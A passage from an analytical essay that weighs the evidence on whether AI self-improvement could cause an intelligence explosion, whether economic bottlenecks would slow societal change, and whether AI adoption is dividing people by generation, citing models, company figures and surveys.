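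Speed doesn't help by itself. Walsh adapted an example from Vinge, in which a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess. The example is a reason to doubt that faster chips alone will produce superintelligence. But if a machine can already do research, running it faster or making more copies of it produces more research.

Walsh also objects that physical laws limit what any machine can do, and that some problems get harder so quickly that extra computing power hardly helps. If each additional item in a problem doubles the work, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items. But Walsh admits that approximate methods often work on such problems, and that human intelligence may be well below any limit. A limit far above human level would eventually stop an intelligence explosion but would not prevent one from starting.

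Diminishing returns are a more serious problem. In Walsh's example, each generation of an AI improves by half as much as the last, so it never exceeds twice its original intelligence. But improvements could shrink more slowly and still add up without limit. Whether improvements come faster or slower depends on how quickly the research gets harder compared with how quickly the researchers get better.

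### When would self-improvement run away?

Suppose AI systems do all the research, the number of computers stays fixed, and doubling the performance of AI doubles the research done each month. The last assumption is natural if performance means efficiency, because doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers.

Let *r*, the returns to research, be the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. To double performance, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling of performance takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But research goes twice as fast after each doubling of performance, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

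If the first doubling takes a year, three values of *r* give these results:

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 19% longer | the same | 11% shorter |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 4.8 years | 1 year | about 4 months |
| Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold) | 25 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| Time for twenty doublings (a millionfold) | 164 years | 20 years | 8.3 years |
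| Time for endless doublings | infinite | infinite | 9.2 years |

When *r* is 1.2, the doubling times add up to 1/(1 − 0.891), or about nine times the first, so in theory performance becomes infinite after about nine years. This is hyperbolic growth, like von Foerster's curve for population. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and when *r* is 0.8, progress never stops but keeps slowing down. So an explosion wouldn't follow automatically even if AI did all of its own research.

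*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) describes a similar process in which AI takes over from human engineers once it matches them. In the basic model, AI then improves at a rate proportional to the square of its level. As an illustration, Kendiukhov supposes that AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months. It would catch up in about ten years, and its level would become infinite about two years later.

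These dates mean little, because the square is a very strong assumption. In terms of *r*, AI improves at a rate proportional to its level raised to the power 2 − 1/*r*. This power reaches 2 only if *r* is infinite, which means that research never gets harder. But Kendiukhov points out that as long as people do the research, the same exponential trend fits many different assumptions about what AI would do later. An acceleration while AI was gradually taking over the research would be much better evidence.

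Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can reach infinity only if the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero, and that this makes infinite growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Kendiukhov gets such a curve when the growth rate of AI rises only with the logarithm of its level.

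*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats this delay as a separate quantity, alongside the gain from better AI and the growing difficulty of research. Developers have to train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. If no doubling could take less than a month, growth with *r* = 1.2 would eventually settle at twelve doublings a year, or about a 4,000-fold increase. Most people would still call that an explosion, so the delay could prevent infinite growth without ruling out a singularity.

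### How large are the returns to research?

Ideas seem to get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found that steady progress required more and more research. They estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

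An intelligence explosion is still possible if ideas get harder to find, because *r* can be well above 1 even then. The number of chip researchers grew eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled roughly twenty times, which implies an *r* of about 5. This didn't lead to runaway progress because the better chips weren't doing the research.

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train an AI to a given level. They assume that research effort triples every year, because staff numbers and computing power have both grown roughly that fast. They also assume that efficiency triples every year, which makes *r* equal to 1, exactly on the dividing line. But they list other estimates of efficiency too, and the choice matters a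 great deal:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | more than three times as long |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 15% longer |
| Initial training, the estimate they adopt | 3 times | 1 | the same |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 8% shorter |
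| All stages, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 30% shorter |

The last two columns assume that research effort triples every year, which is also uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If running AI for coding had become a large part of its research, total effort was growing much faster than threefold a year, and the same gains in efficiency would imply lower returns. All these estimates come from years when people did most of the research and kept adding computers. Returns could be quite different if AI did all the research with a fixed number of computers.

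In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) consider AI that could handle the whole research cycle, from choosing questions to training new systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite their work as evidence that past discoveries in AI alone don't speed up new ones enough to cause runaway acceleration. AI would have to supply the rest of the feedback by doing the research.

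The September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* relies on higher returns. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. According to 董静, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026), the paper cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. Published estimates therefore fall on both sides of 1, and a fairly small error could change the predicted outcome from a slowdown to runaway acceleration.

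### Would computing power hold research back?

Forethought notes that sceptics often focus on hardware. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models.

Suppose that AI multiplies the amount of thinking by a thousand, while the computing power for experiments stays the same. The effect depends on how well thinking can replace experiments:

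| How well thinking can replace experiments | Increase in research |
|---|---|
| Completely | about 500-fold |
| Fairly well | about 32-fold |
| Poorly | about twofold |
| Not at all | none |

If *T* is thinking and *E* is experiments, and both start at 1, the formulas are (*T* + *E*)/2, √(*TE*), 2/(1/*T* + 1/*E*) and the smaller of *T* and *E*.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, using changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody is sure whether bigger models need bigger experiments. If they do, a fixed number of computers would allow fewer useful tests as models grew.

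Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be of much use. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that efficiency had improved faster for large models than for small ones. An AI that discovered better algorithms might therefore have to wait for the hardware to run them. But developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have such computers. If so, AIs doing research with a fixed number of computers could look for algorithms that don't need more.

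More capable AI also earns money, which pays for more computers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback can strengthen the loop, but they expect it to work more slowly. That seems right, because companies have to build the chips and data centres first.

AI might also speed up only part of the research. If a training process had two stages that each accounted for half of the cost, and AI could improve only one of them, overall efficiency would at most double, even if that stage became free. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the other stage too. A shortage of good training data could have a similar effect, though AI may learn to produce some of the data.

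### What did AI companies measure in 2026?

The developers' own figures show AI taking over research work very quickly. According to the September paper's summary, Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

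These companies were measuring their own products, and the share of work AI does differs from how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 80% it would go five times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration could come when the last of the work is automated, so a modest effect so far is weak evidence against a large one later. But companies probably automate the easiest work first, and the last few per cent could take a long time.

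Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

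People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI made experienced software developers slower, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about the speed of research in 2026, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

Many people consider judgement the hardest part of research to automate. In one test of it, Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests that AI's weakness in judgement may not last, though one company's test of its own model can't establish how well AI would run a long project.

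The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies said the companies were close to fully automating AI research. The institute found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but thought people understood much less about how much automation would accelerate AI. The evidence above fits that judgement.

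### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI had reached what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more people or computers. To calculate the strength of this loop, they multiply *r* by the effect of more capable AI on research effort and by the effect of greater efficiency on AI's capability. Progress accelerates by itself if the result is above 1.

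The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining the results of many tests into one score. By one estimate, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, doubling efficiency has to double research effort, so each point has to increase research effort by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have needed to do about 15% more research with the new model than with the old one.

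The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. If AI made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, the average gain was about 9% per point, and the loop would be a little more than half as strong as it needs to be.

This result changes a good deal with the speed-up and with *r*:

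| Speed-up from AI | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.07 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Each number is the strength of the loop, calculated as *r* × 6.5 × ln(speed-up)/16. The strength passes 1 only for the largest speed-up and the highest returns, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate. Research needs computing power as well as people, so making people four times as productive increases research by less than four times.

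But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold speed-up came with the last eight points, each added about 17%, which is above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their calibration is "very loose" and a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, and they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

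The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2. He refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so his estimate isn't independent of theirs. In the table, a speed-up of 1.4 times gives a strength in his range when *r* is 1 or 1.2. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how far to trust engineers who say AI makes them four times as productive.

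Naam also sees no sign of runaway acceleration in the measured progress of AI, and argues that keeping up even the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He still expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

A loop too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress. If the numbers of people and computers keep growing as before, a loop of strength *s* eventually multiplies the rate of progress by 1/(1 − *s*), which is about 2.3 for a strength of 0.56 and 1.2 for 0.14. Progress would then continue at that faster, steady rate. Generational labels could survive steady progress much better than continued acceleration, which concentrates most of the change in the youngest band.

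### A year of progress in five weeks

The September paper is by Hinton, Bengio and others, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, all writing in a personal capacity. They point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more because companies can copy AI systems and run them side by side. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks.

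By one estimate, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all AI research and returns stayed in the cited range. Work that takes a year now would then take about five weeks.

The simple model above gives a slower result. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles about every 7.6 months. From there, a tenfold speed-up would take about two years when *r* is 1.9 and about five when *r* is 1.2. Research would need an initial jump to get there in a year and a half. Millions of AI researchers might provide that jump if they had enough computing power for experiments.

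A tenfold speed-up also requires a lot of room for improvement. It would take about twenty doublings of efficiency, a millionfold gain, if *r* = 1.2, but only about seven, or a 130-fold gain, if *r* = 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues say that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. The estimate is therefore much more plausible at the upper end of the range for *r* than at the lower end.

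The paper doesn't treat an explosion as certain. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the paper says that hardware limits, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns could slow or prevent one. The timing is also tentative. Stan reports that some extrapolations in the paper have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Forecasts of automation are easy to confuse with forecasts of acceleration. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. That is a forecast of full automation, which might or might not cause a runaway. In August 2025 METR asked forecasters about acceleration itself, measured by the growth of computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The median expert gave a 20% chance that this growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone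 with an excellent prediction record, gave 8%.

Opinion may have shifted since then. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Such a shift can reflect new evidence, but it doesn't measure how strong the loop is.

AI companies could help measure it. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast efficiency is growing, how they divide their research spending between people and computing power, and how many of their technical advances come from AI. They also suggest a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable AI increases researchers' productivity. A company could give a new model to some research teams a few months before the others, then compare the groups' progress.

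## Would society change as fast as AI does?

A tenfold speed-up in AI research wouldn't by itself change how people grow up. For a singularity to undo generational categories, homes, schools and workplaces would have to change very quickly too. Many economists expect these to lag far behind AI, because the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go.

### When the slowest task sets the pace

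Suppose an estate agent spends half her working hours on paperwork and half showing people round houses, and AI then does all the paperwork instantly. If she spends the extra hours on viewings and finds enough buyers, she sells twice as many houses per hour of work. Further improvements in the AI's paperwork would not raise her sales, because every sale still needs a viewing. As with partly automated AI research, when AI takes over a share *f* of the working time, output per hour is multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*).

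Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat the whole economy's output as the result of many tasks that complement one another, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. As machines get cheaper, the price of what they make falls. People don't want much more of it, so they spend a growing share of their money on whatever is still slow and expensive to produce. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Farming's productivity, for example, has risen enormously while its share of the economy has fallen towards zero.

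In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do each year, until people do hardly any. Output nevertheless grows at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

This could explain why past inventions didn't make growth accelerate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. The economist Charles Jones points out that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the people who use it are not 100 million times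 more productive.

### How much could partial automation add?

Whether society would change as fast as AI does depends on how easily one task can replace another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Whenever *σ* is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even with an endless supply of some tasks. If *σ* is 1 or above, an endless supply of just one task would make output infinite.

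In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti imagine that AI does part of the economy's work infinitely well while everything else stays the same. If that part accounts for a share *s* of all costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)):

| Share of the economy that AI does infinitely well | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
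|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use a *σ* of 0.3. At that value, AI that did half of all human work, which they take to be roughly everything people can do at a computer, would make the economy only 19% bigger. But this calculation leaves out any work the displaced office workers could do in the remaining jobs. If they all moved into those jobs and did them as well as the people already there, a similar calculation would give a gain of about 48%. The real gain would probably start near the lower figure and rise as people retrained.

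They also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research, which brings more automation. In one version, machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual American rate, so the real economy is already growing more slowly than the simulated one.

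These results depend on weak data. To estimate past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". In their main estimate for American business, machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

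### Life can change a lot while growth stays slow

The weak-link argument is about output, which is a poor measure of how much growing up differs from one generation to the next. About half of American workers farmed in 1870, and fewer than 2% do now. The shift away from farming changed where people lived, how long they went to school and whom they met, but growth stayed near 2% a year throughout.

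The speed at which machines take over people's work may be a better guide. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 67% of tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023, which means the human share halved about every forty years. In the computer-industry version of their model, automation starts at 4% a year, a rate that would halve the human share about every seventeen years. If basic conditions changed that often, just over half of people would still live through all the years from 17 to 25 under one set of conditions, so generations could still form. For the human share to halve within those eight formative years, automation would have to run at nearly 9% a year.

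These figures cover only work, and losing half of the remaining tasks needn't change family life or friendship. Still, weak links are a better reason to doubt explosive growth than to doubt that AI will transform working lives.

Weak links could make some kinds of change come sooner. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to one link can do great harm. Somebody could use an AI that is superhuman at programming to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Even if economic growth did not rise, such a disaster might leave a lasting mark on people who were young at the time, as Jaeger thought wars and economic crises do.

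### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building applications with them, and adopting those applications. Each happens at its own pace, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full economic and social effects to take decades. Their category of "normal" technology includes important ones such as electricity, to which they compare AI.

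Their September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, divides adoption into two steps. People first learn to use a product and change their habits. Organisations and laws then have to adapt, which often requires many people to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it. A more capable AI wouldn't remove that sort of obstacle.

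Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't slowing it down. In competitive fields such as law, each side can use the time saved to try to outdo the other. If both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many documents, the judge doesn't reach a verdict any sooner.

When asked what 2027 will look like, they answer "pretty much like the world in 2025". They base this partly on how little people use the AI already available. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. About 12% of American doctors surveyed in 2024 used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

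A barrier can also disappear quickly, as it did with the thinking models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with software that chose the right model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The company had changed the default, so people used them without learning a new skill or changing their routines. Changing a default works only where the obstacle is inconvenience, which wasn't the case with rebuilding air traffic control.

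In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, his reply to the essay, Scott Alexander was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor said so little about recursive self-improvement, which he considers central. They answered that AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design, and that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. The second point looks much weaker now that AI companies report handing so much of their research to AI. The first point doesn't depend on the second, although Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if self-improvement succeeds.

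*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that AI could spread slowly and still be different in kind from earlier technologies. This may be true, and it matters for safety, but it doesn't support the claim that AI will undo generational categories, because that claim depends on fast change.

### How long did electricity take?

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and didn't reach half until about 1920. Large productivity gains came only in the 1920s.

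In 1990, the economic historian Paul David explained why factories were slow to benefit from electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove every machine through a system of overhead shafts and belts. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand beside a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings. But this required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still made money.

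Someone who was 20 when Edison's station opened was almost 60 by the time half of factory power was electric. Even a complete change in factory work, spread over that many years, could span two or three generational bands.

AI doesn't need new wires or buildings to reach most users, because it runs on phones and computers they already own. But an office's meetings and approvals may be like the factory's shafts and belts. A company that gives AI to its existing departments and keeps those routines is doing much what the early factory owners did. Nobody knows how long it takes to redesign an office, though it should be quicker than replacing a factory.

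The history of information technology also suggests that forty years is too long an estimate. Productivity gains from information technology came faster and were larger than the early gains from steam. An article comparing the two in the International Monetary Fund's magazine (2025) concludes that society has become better at using new technologies.

### How fast is AI spreading?

ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its launch in November 2022, which people often cite as proof of record-breaking adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these users were trying it out of curiosity, and that a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown to only 200 million users.

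Growth didn't stay slow. The early figure was an outside estimate of monthly users, but OpenAI has also published weekly numbers:

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |

The number of AI users doubled every six to nine months. That rate couldn't have lasted long, since three and a half more doublings would have covered everyone alive. From here on, finding out what people use AI for will reveal more than counting users.

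American firms adopted AI more slowly than individuals did. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, doubling about every sixteen months. Late in 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead, and the share nearly doubled, mainly because the question was broader. The survey counts a bakery with three employees and a supermarket chain as one firm each, so it doesn't show how many workers use AI or how much they use it.

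Some professions adopt AI much faster than the average firm. Coding agents, which can write and test whole programs on their own, became common products in the first half of 2025. By February 2026, an estimated 22 to 29% of about 128,000 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, had adopted them.

### Much more code, a few more programs

Programmers took up AI early, so their work shows what happens when a profession adopts it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who began using AI tools with similar developers who had not. They counted commits, the separate changes that developers save to a project. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. The gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

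Much less of this reached users. Commits rose 180%, projects 50% and releases only 30%, so developers made a little over twice as many commits per release as before. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

They think human work is the bottleneck, since somebody has to decide what to build, check it and get it to customers. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, even lower than the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. The estimate is good evidence for weak links in a field where AI is strong and faces few physical obstacles.

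An elasticity of 0.25 means that AI in its present form is a poor substitute for the human part of the job, but it doesn't show how long this bottleneck will last. Some of the new projects may also need more time before release. Total use of apps might hardly rise even if programmers had no bottleneck, because people have only so many hours to spend on them.

### What if AI could do every task?

Aghion and colleagues accept that if people are the weak link, an AI that could do everything people do would remove it. Once machines make all goods, a society can use its output to build more machines, so human labor no longer limits production. With continuing technical progress, growth then keeps getting faster. In their model, if machines also do all the research, output becomes infinite at a finite date. When *σ* is exactly 1, this can happen even before automation is complete.

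So the two sides disagree less about the theory than about how soon AI could do nearly everything. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that they differ largely because economists see weak links as a serious constraint. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor that also criticizes Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because its author expects automation much earlier than Jones does.

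Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments and considered explosive growth this century about as likely as not, provided that AI could do almost every task. They add that bottlenecks wouldn't prevent enormous temporary gains. In the table above, automating 95% of the economy multiplies output by 20 when *σ* is 0.5. Spread over twenty years, that would be growth of about 16% a year, after which growth would slow. If *σ* were 0.3, growth over the same twenty years would be only about 6.6% a year.

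In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built GATE, a model that lets users try out their own assumptions. In the model, more computing power makes it possible to automate more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. GATE includes frictions, such as higher costs for investing very quickly, but it can still produce explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. These models show that frictions don't rule out explosive growth, but they can't show that it is likely, because the results depend on the assumed speed of automation.

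AI might also make its own adoption easier. A factory owner had to rebuild around the electric motor, but an AI that could learn a firm's routines like a new employee might fit into the firm as it was. New firms designed around AI could also take customers from those that were slow to change. Both routes would work less well where the law requires a human decision or customers want to deal with a person.

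Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Most of these add little to economic growth. But if people keep raising and teaching children, much of what shapes a generation could change more slowly than the rest of the economy, even during an explosion.

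### What evidence would favour each side?

| Measure | If bottlenecks persist | If AI removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Software releases and use | Keep lagging behind coding activity | Catch up with it |
| Pay for tasks that AI can't yet do | Rises as other work gets cheaper | Falls once AI can do those tasks too |
| Growth in income per person | Stays close to 2% a year, or rises slowly | Stays several times higher for years |
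| Share of income that goes to owners of capital | Settles well below 100% | Rises towards 100% |
| Time from a new AI ability to changed routines at work | A decade or more | A few years at most |

Growth will probably be one of the last of these measures to show whether society is changing as fast as AI. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people always keep some essential tasks. Income shares are hard to interpret too. Capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, but most of that rise came before ChatGPT was released.

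Software is the best place to look first, because a finished program can reach millions of people within a day and nobody has to build anything to run it. If releases and use still lag far behind coding several years from now, it will be hard to believe that AI will transform schools or hospitals in less time than that. If they catch up, the same test will apply to manual work, where AI needs capable robots as well as good software.

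## Is the spread of AI dividing people by generation so far?

Software can become available to people of every age on the same day, but they don't all start using it at once. If young people take up AI much sooner than older people and keep using it differently throughout their lives, AI will make generations more distinct. Twenty-five years ago, people expected computers and the internet to do this, and researchers have since tested the idea.

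### Digital natives and digital immigrants

In *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants* (2001), Marc Prensky, a designer of educational games, called the spread of digital technology a "singularity" after which there was "absolutely no going back". He meant a break with the past, not machines more intelligent than people. He thought it had divided people sharply by age, the opposite of what the argument about generational categories predicts.

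Prensky called students who had grown up with computers, video games and mobile phones "digital natives". He estimated that the average new college graduate had spent less than 5,000 hours reading and more than 10,000 playing video games. He called everyone older a "digital immigrant", who could learn the new language but would always keep an accent. His examples of the accent included printing out emails and phoning to ask whether an email had arrived. Margaret Mead had made the same comparison thirty years earlier, but Prensky added that the natives' brains had probably changed physically.

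His own evidence fits poorly with such a lasting divide. In the second part of the article, he cited research showing that the brain reorganises itself throughout life, for example when blind people learn Braille. If so, the immigrants' brains should adapt to computers too.

Bennett, Maton and Kervin (2008), in *The 'digital natives' debate*, reviewed the research and found scant evidence for a generation of digital natives. In a survey of 4,374 students at 13 American institutions, 93% owned a computer and almost all used email, but only about 21% made their own content for the web. Multitasking was not new either, since earlier children had done homework in front of the television. Bennett and colleagues suggested that digital natives might differ from one another as much as they differed from older people. But the surveys they relied on mostly covered students and children, so the results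 could show variation among young people but not how young people compared with their parents.

Helsper and Eynon (2009), in *Digital natives*, used a 2007 survey of 2,350 people in Britain aged 14 and over, of whom 1,578 used the internet. They tested whether behaviour that Prensky considered native, such as multitasking and turning to the internet first for information, was related to age, years of experience online, or breadth of use (how many of twelve kinds of activity a person did online).

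Age, experience and breadth of internet use all mattered, and breadth of use usually mattered most. Among internet users, the correlation between age and confidence online was −0.20, so age explained about 4% of the variation. The correlation with confidence was 0.38 for experience and 0.49 for breadth of use. Better-educated people were also more confident. Internet use fell most steeply after 55, so most teachers and parents of young children were already online.

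These results are strong evidence against the idea that there are two separate kinds of people, but they probably understate the importance of age. The comparison left out people who didn't use the internet, many of whom were old. It was also biased toward breadth of use as an explanation, because three of the outcomes (checking facts, training and following current affairs online) were among the twelve activities that Helsper and Eynon counted to measure breadth.

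Later data on AI suggest that the steep fall after 55 had more to do with age than with birth cohort. People who were 46 to 54 in 2007 were on the younger side of it. By early 2026 they were about 65 to 73, and only 23% of Americans aged 65 and over used AI chatbots. If this cohort had kept its place, it would have been nearly as quick to take up chatbots as younger people were. (The comparison is rough, because it joins British data to American data, and the internet was much older in 2007 than chatbots were in 2026.)

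### How far behind are older people?

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the share of American adults who use ChatGPT in four successive years:

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Gap between youngest and oldest | Variation that age explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% | 42 points | 10% |
| Early 2025 | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% | 48 points | 13% |
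| Early 2024 | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% | 37 points | 9% |
| July 2023 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% | 29 points | 7% |

The last column is the variance between the four age groups divided by the variance among all adults, assuming the groups make up 20%, 33%, 24% and 23% of adults.

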